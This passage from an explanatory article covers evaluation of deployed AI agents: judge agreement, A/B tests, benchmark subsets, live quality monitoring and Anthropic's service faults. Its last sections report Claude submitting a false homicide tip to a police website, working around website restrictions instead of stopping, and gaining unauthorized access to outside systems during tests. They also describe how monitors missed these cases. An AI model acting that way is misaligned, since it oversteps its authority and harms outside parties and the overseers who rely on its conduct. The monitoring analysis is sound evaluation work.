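Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out its usual mix of verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two raters grade 100 conversations and each passes 90. They both pass 84, both fail 4 and disagree on 12, so pₒ is 0.88. By chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. If each rater had passed 50 conversations instead, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

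Seven models judged card reissues, first with the starter instructions and then with GEPA's. With the starter instructions, kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.109 between the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families and zero between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. With GEPA's instructions, kappa rose to 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. It was 0.895 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3.

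Gupta and colleagues attribute the earlier kappa of zero to GPT-4.1-mini giving every conversation the same verdict. On a set split almost evenly between passes and fails, the model would then be right about half the time, yet they report 77.8% accuracy for it with the starter instructions. The two results may come from different prompts or samples.

High agreement shows that the instructions leave less room for interpretation, but the verdicts can still be wrong, because judges that follow the same mistaken instruction will make the same mistake. In the published results, a kappa of 0.745 on an evenly split set means that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini disagreed on about 13% of conversations. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on 18%, so both models must have been wrong on at least 5%. Gupta and colleagues describe their instructions as stable across vendors, but all seven models come from OpenAI.

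Using judges from several vendors may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, with 100 human labels for each pair of sentences. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges. When they were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have done so 99.99% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that judges agreed with one another more than with human labels. Nubank can therefore tell whether its judges are right only by comparing their verdicts with the analysts' labels.

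### Rollout and live results

When a version passed the judges, Nubank released it to 1% of traffic, then to more if it did well. The first version of the card-delivery agent, V0, could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to staff. Later versions added the routine, delivery and customer data, the ability to reissue a card, rules for choosing tools, limits on length, and a way to detect frustrated customers and hand them over.

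The main live measure is the transactional net promoter score (tNPS). Right after the conversation, customers answer a survey about how likely they are to recommend the service. Such scores are usually the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of unhappy ones. The table shows the A/B results for all five agents in percentage points.

| Agent | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | tNPS compared with expert staff |
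|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the one decline to temporary failures in requests to the language model. Because customers were randomly assigned, the results are good evidence that the new agents did better than what they replaced. Still, the paper gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for these tests. A/B tests can also mislead, as they did before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

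The bank measures satisfaction with agents and with staff separately, so an agent can improve its score by passing difficult customers to a person, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Such handoffs probably don't explain most of the card-delivery gain, since the share of requests resolved without staff rose by 29 points at the same time. But they do bias the comparison with staff in the agents' favor, because staff get the cases the agents could not handle.

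### Do offline gains predict satisfaction?

Across versions V0 to V10 of the card-delivery agent, lower failure rates were associated with higher satisfaction. Compared with V0, V8 and V10 cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and had the largest tNPS gains, about 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline improvements reliably predict live ones, which would let the bank run fewer live experiments.

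Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that V0 lacked some tools. An agent that cannot look up a delivery fails the delivery-data check and also disappoints the customer. Adding the tool improves both results, but that doesn't mean a rewording that raises the judges' scores will also improve customer satisfaction.

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, shows how strong this effect can be with a constructed example of two kinds of change. Within each kind, offline gains don't predict live gains. But one kind does better on both measures on average, so when the two are pooled, offline gains appear to explain 81% of the variation in live gains. Schultzberg therefore advises teams to study each kind of change separately. Nubank's eleven versions mix new tools, new instructions and a new model. The closest to a clean comparison is between the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 versions.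 The GPT-5 version had lower failure rates on everything except conciseness and did better with customers, but that is only one pair.

Results from the other agents also suggest that there is no fixed ratio between the drop in judged failures and the gain in satisfaction. For the debt-management agent, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. The credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points and gained 4.5 points of satisfaction. These figures come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a team that used one agent's results to predict another's would have been far off.

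Eleven versions are also too few to support a gate that approves some changes without live tests. Schultzberg derives such a gate for a hypothetical support agent whose offline gains explain 60% of the variation in live gains. To keep the risk of harm from any one release at 10% or less, the gate approves a change only if its measured offline gain is at least 2.9 points. It approves 14% of changes, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to an A/B test. In simulations of a stricter gate with a 5% risk limit, a team that estimated the relationship between offline and live gains from 100 past changes still had a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit.

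Noise can also hide a real relationship. In the same example, measurement error would make the 60% look like 24%, so a weak correlation doesn't prove that an offline test is useless.

Evidence from other products is mixed on whether an LLM judge's scores predict live results. *A/B Agent (2026)*, on a system that proposes strategies for A/B tests, reports a correlation of 0.67 between a judge's overall scores and live results. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline experiments from Upworthy and found that a judge's ratings of how clearly each headline described its article explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. Even an accurate judge can measure something that customers care little about. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria (2026)* cites a study in which criteria related to trust predicted sales and criteria related to technical ability did not.

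### Did the loop cause the gains?

The judges also screened out unpromising variants, so there is little evidence about how customers would have reacted to them. Nubank therefore wouldn't know if the judges had rejected a version that customers would have liked. The screening probably didn't create the correlation, because removing weak variants narrows the range of scores, which usually makes a relationship look weaker.

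There was also no comparison team that built the same agents without the loop. While the judges were in use, the card-delivery agent gained tools and a newer model, and its developers gained experience. Perhaps a team that read transcripts and ran A/B tests would have reached something like V10 anyway. Most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed worked roughly that way, without a set of tasks with known answers. Success in five different areas is unlikely to be luck, but all five agents were built with the same process, so we can't tell how much the process contributed. Gupta and colleagues' claim that better evaluation speeds up development is plausible, but they don't compare development times with and without it.

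Testing a random sample of the gate's decisions would take fewer resources. Schultzberg recommends this for gates that release changes without an A/B test, because offline scores can stop predicting live results without anyone noticing. In one simulation, changes began to raise the offline score without helping users. The share of harmful releases rose to 31%, instead of the promised 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs, while running A/B tests on a random 40% of releases detected it in 96%. Nubank already tests its releases live, but it lacks live data on rejected versions. Giving a random few of them 1% of traffic would provide that data and expose relatively few customers to a worse agent.

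### Criteria drift

People often change their standards as they grade, although everything so far treats the analysts' labels as a fixed standard. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners build automatic graders for a model that extracted names from tweets. Two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, both wanted to require this of only most items. Others added criteria when they found kinds of error they hadn't expected.

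Even a criterion that stays the same can mean different things to different people. All the participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to leave out "Nike" if the name appeared in the tweet only as "#Nike", while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. The same piece of code matched the second person's grades but not the first's.

A fixed judge applies the standard people used when they labeled its examples. If the analysts later change their standard, the judge keeps applying the old one, and its accuracy on the old test set stays the same. New versions of the agent make such a change more likely. V0 could not reissue a card, for example, so the analysts could not learn from its conversations how an agent might get that wrong.

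Nubank's analysts worked from written procedures, so their standards may well be steadier than those of nine people in sessions of about an hour. But a majority vote hides any remaining disagreement, since a 2–1 vote produces the same label as a 3–0 vote. A team can check for drift by having people label conversations from each new version. If it then changes the judge, it also has to regrade the current version, or the two versions will be graded by different standards.

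New kinds of failure are harder to catch because each of Nubank's judges checks for only one thing. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf (2026)* describes an educational AI product whose developers added five broad judges to catch problems that the specific judges were not designed to detect. Each broad judge had to check a whole conversation against every instruction in force, and calibration could not lower their alarm rates to those of the judges in regular use.

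## Repeating a benchmark at affordable cost: Meta's analytics agent

Nubank's team reruns its judges after every edit to a prompt, which is practical only if a round of tests is quick and cheap. A round takes about three hours for Meta's analytics agent, which answers plain-language questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its main benchmark has 519 questions written by Meta's analysts, and an automated grader marks each answer as a pass or a fail. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) used 574 runs of this benchmark from a 52-day period, about 11 a day, to test how many questions developers could skip and still know the score.

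Running 519 questions 574 times takes nearly 300,000 attempts, and each attempt can involve many calls to models and tools. She and Lin measure savings in questions, not dollars, but public leaderboards give a rough idea of the price. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or a little under $2 each. At that price, Meta's runs would have cost about $550,000, though the true figure could be very different because it depends heavily on the model and harness. Ndzomga (2026) reports in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that running 50 coding tasks on the same leaderboard cost a median of $163 and a maximum of $1,600.

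### Calibrating on earlier runs, testing on later ones

She and Lin split the runs by date. They used the 287 runs from days 1 to 28 for calibration, to learn which questions are hard and which results rarely change. They used the 287 runs from days 29 to 52 for testing. For each test run, a method was given the results for only some of the questions and had to estimate the run's pass rate on the full benchmark.

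This split suits an agent that keeps changing, because developers in practice have only earlier versions to learn from. A random split would often have put two runs of nearly the same version, perhaps hours apart, on opposite sides. A method could then have done well just by reusing one run's results as its estimate for the other.

The choice of split can change the conclusion. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a language model's full score from at most 50 questions. When the old and new models came from the same pool, fitting a regression to a random sample reduced the average error by 37% compared with reporting the sample's pass rate. When the new models were stronger than the old ones, most methods no longer beat the sample's pass rate. Meta's test was probably less demanding, because She and Lin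 suggest that the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. Their results therefore apply better to routine updates than to a major change of model.

### Random samples and stored results

The simplest method is to run a random sample of the questions and report the pass rate. Its error is easy to predict. If the agent passes 80% of the questions (an assumed figure), the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points for a sample of 100. But the benchmark has only 519 questions, so the sample contains 19% of them. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √((519 − 100) / (519 − 1)), or 0.90, which reduces it to 3.6 points. If errors follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring the sign, is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 2.9 points. She and Lin report 2.94. The same calculation gives 1.8 points for 200 questions and 1.2 for 300, and they report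 1.79 and 1.18.

Historical caching skips questions whose results have been stable over the past week. For example, if the agent passed a question in at least 95% of recent runs, the harness can record a pass without running it. Caching was less accurate than random sampling. With 69% of the questions still running, its average error was 1.54 points, compared with 0.93 for a random sample of about that size. When She and Lin reused only results that had been the same in every recent run, caching saved little, since 82% of the questions still had to run.

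Rounding probably explains part of the error. Under a looser rule, a question that the agent passes 80% of the time counts as a pass every time, which would raise every estimate if there were many such questions. A similar error in every run has little effect on their ranking, and caching ranked runs well. When only 20% of the questions were run, its scores were off by 7.36 points on average, but its rankings were nearly as good as those from a random sample of similar size.

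Caching can also hide regressions, which is a more serious problem. It skips questions that the agent has always passed, so if the agent starts failing one, it still gets credit until someone runs that question again.

### Measuring difficulty

The other two methods use item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. It places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a run passes a question is

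P(pass) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(θ − β) )

where θ is the run's ability and β is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is 2 units above difficulty, it is 88%, and if ability is 2 units below, it is 12%. A computer estimates all these numbers from the table of past passes and failures.

To build a subset of 100 questions, She and Lin sorted all 519 by difficulty and cut the list into 100 bands of five or six. They took the question nearest the middle of each band and gave it a weight equal to the band's share of the benchmark. Every later run uses the same 100 questions. Their preferred score combines this weighted pass rate with the model's predictions for the other questions, but the predictions barely help. With 200 questions, adding the predictions reduced the average error from 1.43 to 1.40 points.

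Sorting by difficulty requires only one number per question, but more elaborate ways of choosing the subset did worse. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), which inspired Meta's approach, shrank language-model benchmarks by a factor of up to about 100 by grouping questions with similar statistical profiles and taking one from each group. At Meta, this method was less accurate than random sampling for subsets of 200 questions or more. She and Lin suggest that one agent's runs may contain too few distinct patterns of success and failure to form good groups.

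### Choosing the next question

Adaptive testing picks each question in light of the answers so far. She and Lin adapted a procedure from Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*. The procedure starts with an ability estimate of zero and picks the question with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow down the estimate. In the Rasch model this is

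I = p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of a pass. Suppose the current estimate of θ is 1, and three questions remain, with difficulties of −1, 0.9 and 3. The predicted chances are 88%, 52% and 12%, so the information is 0.10, 0.25 and 0.10, and the agent gets the middle question. If it passes, the ability estimate rises and the next question is likely to be harder. If it fails, the next is likely to be easier.

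*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, a 2009 statistics paper, proves that this rule is the best possible for the Rasch model as the number of questions grows. The proof does not cover short tests. With 50 questions, Meta's Rasch version had an average error of 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for random sampling.

The procedure looks for questions that the agent has about a 50% chance of passing, so a strong agent and a weak one may both pass about half of the questions they get. This makes the raw pass rate unusable as a score. The method instead estimates total passes by adding the actual passes to the sum of the predicted chances of passing each skipped question. If an agent passes 100 of 200 questions and the model predicts 300 passes on the other 319, the estimated score is 400 out of 519, or 77%.

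She and Lin also tried a model with several abilities. One version of an agent might be better at finding the right table and another at calculating with dates, and a single ability cannot represent that difference. In this model, each question depends on some abilities more than others, and the procedure favors questions that test abilities that are still uncertain after earlier answers.

### Which method came closest

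The table gives results for 100, 200 and 300 questions, in that order. The error is the average distance from the full score, in percentage points. Spearman's and Kendall's correlations compare the ranking of the 287 test runs with the ranking by full scores, and both equal 1 if the two rankings are identical.

| Method | Average error | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 / 1.79 / 1.18 | 0.911 / 0.957 / 0.975 | 0.751 / 0.829 / 0.875 |
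| Fixed subset spread over difficulty | 2.65 / 1.40 / 0.99 | 0.930 / 0.972 / 0.981 | 0.770 / 0.859 / 0.887 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 / 1.37 / 0.79 | 0.923 / 0.972 / 0.986 | 0.760 / 0.873 / 0.920 |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 / 1.03 / 0.58 | 0.954 / 0.982 / 0.992 | 0.819 / 0.894 / 0.933 |

Adaptive testing with several abilities was the most accurate at every size. With 200 questions, it did about as well as the fixed subset with 300. The fixed subset was only modestly better than random sampling. A random sample of 250 questions had an error of 1.46 points, about the same as the subset with 200. Most of the saving therefore comes from running fewer questions. She and Lin did not test a regression on a random sample, the simple method that did well in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It might have been competitive here, with 287 past runs to learn from.

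Ndzomga points out that adding 1 to Kendall's correlation and dividing by 2 gives the chance that a random pair of runs is in the right order. For the fixed subset with 200 questions, this is 93%. But many pairs are easy to order because their scores are very different, while an incumbent and a candidate often have similar scores.

She and Lin also tested the fixed subset, without recalibrating it, on 299 runs of five other families of agents. With 200 questions, the average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling, so the difficulty estimates also worked well for these agents. In one family of 51 runs, however, the Spearman correlation was only 0.51, lower than random sampling's 0.62, even though the average error was 1.67 points. The runs in that family probably had similar scores, so small errors were enough to change their ranking. She and Lin acknowledge that they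 did not measure how often a partial run would miss a regression or change the decision of a release gate.

### Why Meta deployed the fixed subset

Meta deployed the fixed subset despite its larger error, and developers can choose between 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions. Meta's evaluation system runs questions in parallel, but adaptive testing selects each new question using earlier answers, so an adaptive run could take longer even with fewer questions. With a fixed subset, developers also know the workload in advance and can compare two versions question by question to find out what changed.

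Building the subset requires little history. When She and Lin used the 14 runs of a single day, the error with 200 questions was 1.41 points, almost the same as with four weeks of data. This probably depends on the agent being stable, and they recommend recalibrating after any significant change to the model, prompts, tools or harness.

A fixed subset that covers the whole range of difficulty also keeps some easy questions, which help to detect regressions. Adaptive testing tends to avoid easy questions because they have low Fisher information. A question that an agent passes 98% of the time has a Fisher information of 0.02, less than a tenth of the maximum. By this measure, the suite of nearly always passed tasks that Anthropic recommends for catching regressions would have almost no value in an adaptive test.

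Ndzomga deliberately leaves out the easiest and hardest tasks, keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. On eight public benchmarks, this preserved rankings better than choosing tasks across the full range of difficulty, with an average correlation of 0.91 compared with 0.88. That may suit a public leaderboard, but a team checking its agent for regressions needs the easy tasks too.

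### Errors that a full run also has

All these errors measure how closely a partial run estimates the full score of that same run. The full score can itself misrepresent the agent's quality. For example, if the automated grader fails correct answers, the full score will be too low, and so will an accurate estimate of it.

A second full run of the same version would also give a somewhat different score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which in theory makes the output repeatable.

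If Meta's scores on the full benchmark vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of those coding agents, the measured difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Testing both versions on a fixed subset of 200 questions would raise this to about 3.3 points if the errors in their scores were independent. The actual increase is probably smaller, because both versions answer the same questions. Developers could run the subset two and a half times for the price of one full run, but repeating it would not remove any bias from the choice of questions.

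The benchmark may also be a poor match for what users ask. The analysts wrote its questions, and none come from user data, so even a perfect estimate of the full score would not show whether users get better answers. Some of the savings might be better spent on different questions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks. They estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of using one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 means a ranking free of noise. This is because a model's advantage on one benchmark often does not carry over to others. Something similar could well be true of Meta's agent. If so, a second set of questions based on recent requests would be more useful than running more of the original 519.

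### Tuning against the subset

Developers who see the same 100 questions several times a day will fix the failures they see. Each question in the subset represents about five in the benchmark, which exaggerates the effect of these fixes. If a developer adds five hints to the prompt, and each corrects the answer to one question in the subset and changes nothing else, the estimated score rises by about 5 points, while the full score rises by 5/519, or about 1 point. With a subset of 400 questions, the same fixes would raise the estimate by only about 1.25 points.

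She and Lin's test could not detect this problem because its data came from full runs, where developers had no reason to give the questions in the subset special attention. The reported errors therefore apply to a subset that nobody has tuned against.

When Wang and colleagues had a program improve a harness on one set of tasks, the average gain on held-out tasks was zero. *HarnessCompass*, a system by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), tries to prevent this overfitting by rejecting any edit that mentions a particular task or test, or that responds to words found only in certain tasks. Developers who edit prompts by hand could follow the same rule, which would exclude the five hints above.

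She and Lin recommend running the full benchmark from time to time and comparing its score with the subset's estimate. A team could make this check more sensitive by using only the questions outside the subset, because the full score includes the questions developers have been fixing. It could also replace the question from each difficulty band every few weeks, but it would lose some of the question-by-question comparisons that made the fixed subset attractive. Adaptive testing can have the same problem, since runs with the same answers get the same questions. If developers have studied failures across all 519 questions, even the full score may be too high, and the team will need new held-out questions.

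## Watching quality in live use: faults Anthropic detected late

Meta's benchmark measures the agent only when developers run the test. Between runs, users can start getting worse answers even if nobody has changed the model. This happened at Anthropic in August 2025, when faults in the systems that run Claude degraded some of its answers for weeks.

### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces users' complaints to three separate faults. The first began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads traffic across its servers misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

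When a request went to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The second fault made some models produce text that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code. The third came from new code for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem it addressed. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token.

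| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, with rollout to most platforms by September 16 |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Most probable token dropped | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

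Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives September 17 as the date the incident ended, 43 days after the first fault began.

### Why tests and complaints did not settle it

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding agent may write a syntax error, fix it when the program fails to run, and still pass the test. Anthropic also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a small drop is hard to tell from chance.

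Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The reports were still confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but engineers had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes and did not immediately suspect this routine change.

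Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit when engineers can read conversations with Claude, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug.

Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

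### How live scoring works

Commercial platforms now offer continuous checks of this kind. The harness first records a trace of every run. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a program that samples recent traces about every ten minutes, scores them and sends the scores to a dashboard that charts them over time. The team decides what percentage of traffic to score and can cap the number of traces per round to control costs. With a cap, the monitor checks a smaller share of runs when the agent is busiest.

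The scores come from code or from an LLM judge, and the team has to calibrate the judge as Nubank did. The team compares the latest scores with a baseline, such as the agent's average over the previous month, and sets an alert for any drop larger than a chosen amount. When an alert goes off, an engineer reads the traces behind it to check whether the failures are real.

### How a small fault hides

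Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs a day, the team scores a random 2% of them, and a new fault spoils 1% of all runs. The 200 scored runs will include about two spoiled ones a day, and on 13% of days they will include none.

Two spoiled runs are hard to notice when the agent already fails some runs for ordinary reasons. If it normally fails 5% of its runs, the team expects about 10 failures among 200 runs on a normal day and 12 on a day with the fault. The formula used for the shop's pass rates, applied to a count instead of a rate, gives a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1 failures, so the typical variation from chance alone is larger than the two extra failures.

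If the team sets its alert at 17 failures, it gets a false alarm about once every six weeks. With the fault present, the alert goes off on only about 9% of days, so the team would wait ten or eleven days on average. By then the fault would have spoiled more than 1,000 runs.

| Runs checked per day | Usual failures | Failures with the fault | Standard deviation | Increase in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
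| 200 | 10 | 12 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 120 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 600 | 21.8 | 4.6 |

Pooling daily samples of 200 also gives 2,000 runs, but takes ten days. A judge's mistakes make faults harder to detect. If the judge wrongly fails one good run in ten, it adds about 19 false failures to the 10 real ones in each day's sample.

A narrow check can do much better than a general quality score. If the fault puts Thai characters into English answers, a few lines of code can look for them in all 10,000 runs with almost no compute. The normal count is close to zero, so the four or so cases an hour would stand out the same day. But such a check only finds faults that somebody has thought of, and each one adds false alarms. With twelve independent checks, each as prone to false alarms as the one above, at least one would go off on about a quarter of normal days.

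Recording more about each run is another way to find a small fault. Suppose the two spoiled runs in the sample both went to the same unusual type of server. In the overall score, they are two failures among twelve. Grouped by server type, they are two failures out of two. At the usual failure rate, that would happen by chance once in 400 times. A team that compares many groups will see some coincidences like this, so it would still need to confirm the pattern on new runs.

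### Finding out what changed

Google Cloud describes quality drift as a decline over time caused by changes in users' behavior or outside data. Anthropic's faults were in its own systems, but faults of that kind produce the same decline on a dashboard. Scores can also fall because the judge has changed, for instance if a provider updates the model behind it.

A fixed set of test requests helps to separate these causes. The team sends the set to the live agent every hour, by the same route as users' requests. Because the set is fixed, a change in what users ask cannot lower the score. To check the judge, the team can have it regrade some stored traces and compare the new verdicts with the old ones.

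| Score on live traffic | Score on fixed requests | New grades for stored traces | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Unchanged | Users are asking for different things, or the fixed requests do not trigger the fault |
| Falls | Falls | Unchanged | The agent or one of its tools has changed |
| Falls | Falls | Lower | The judge has become stricter, perhaps alongside another change |

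To find out whether a fault is in the agent or its tools, the team can repeat the requests with stored tool results instead of live ones. If the agent does well with the stored results and badly with the live ones, the problem is probably in a tool, such as a delivery database that has started returning blank addresses.

Fixed requests can also be more sensitive to faults than live traffic, because the team can choose ones that the agent almost always handles correctly. With 100 such requests an hour, the agent completes 2,400 test runs a day. If it normally fails 0.5% of them, or 12, a fault that spoils another 1% would add 24 failures. That increase is about seven standard deviations, compared with two for a similar number of ordinary runs. The real advantage would probably be smaller, because an agent may recover from mistakes more often on easy requests.

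Follow-up messages to Anthropic's models tended to return to the same server, so test requests sent in one long session might have kept reaching an unaffected one. Each test should start a new session. The bug that dropped tokens could spoil the answer to a request on one attempt but not on the next, so running each test once would have shown very little.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March 2026, users again noticed a decline in Claude Code's quality before Anthropic's evaluations did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, attributes the decline to three changes in the harness and the settings it sends to the model. Continuous checks have to go through the whole product, because the API was unaffected and test requests sent directly to it would have shown nothing wrong.

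On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it acts, because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much the loss of quality would matter to users. Users said they would rather have the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

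The second change introduced a bug. From March 26, the harness was supposed to discard Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept discarding reasoning at every later turn, so Claude no longer had its reasons for earlier decisions and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10. A fixed set of test requests would also have missed this bug, unless one of them resumed a session after more than an hour idle.

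On April 16, Anthropic told Claude to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Seeing the drop in both models makes it less likely to be a chance result among many evaluations. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

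Anthropic also lost some users' trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Some users felt the company had been denying a problem they could plainly see.

Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It will also more gradually release changes that might reduce quality. If the company assigns users at random, a gradual release also works as an A/B test, so a change in outside tools cannot explain a difference between the groups.

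### Turning a failure into a regression test

After confirming a failure, engineers can write a test that runs before every later release. They look for the shortest request and the fewest conditions that still produce the failure, then add a grader that detects it. The test should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. If the original example came from a private conversation, engineers can replace it with an invented one that has the same features.

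A test for the forgotten reasoning would start a session, set the clock forward by more than an hour and continue for several turns. A program could then check that the harness was still sending the model its reasoning since the break. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. In 2026 it also used the reasoning bug to test its automated code reviewer. Given the faulty change and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, but a single bug is weak evidence of how well a reviewer works.

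Engineers need many test runs to catch a fault that comes and goes. If it appears in 1% of runs, they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They also have to recreate the conditions that trigger it. The bug that dropped tokens appeared only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, so a test under other conditions could have passed every time.

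### A false tip to the police

Users eventually drew attention to all of these faults. An internal evaluation may have no users to complain, so a mistake can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

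Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic discovered the incident. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after it happened. That would leave less than three weeks between the discovery and the call to the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers several kinds of unintended behavior on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and has notified the agencies.

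A monitor built to detect falling quality is badly suited to finding such cases. One run barely changes an average, and a 2% sample has a 98% chance of missing it. A judge that grades only whether the agent completed its task might even have given the false tip a passing grade. Finding it quickly would require checking every trace for particular actions, such as sending a form to an outside website.

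Anthropic had already struggled to find rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, because a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material for the evaluation organization METR.

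It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. That is 1.9% of the total, nearly the same share as the random sample in the worked example, but the scan chose transcripts in which an incident was possible. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but by the Wilson interval the search could still be one that finds only about half of such cases. A search for break-ins could also miss something less serious, such as a false form.

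Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this behavior less likely. The company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The cutoff protects outside websites even when nobody is reading the traces, but it makes the evaluations less like customers' live use of the agent.

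## Turning human corrections into rules: Agent Gym

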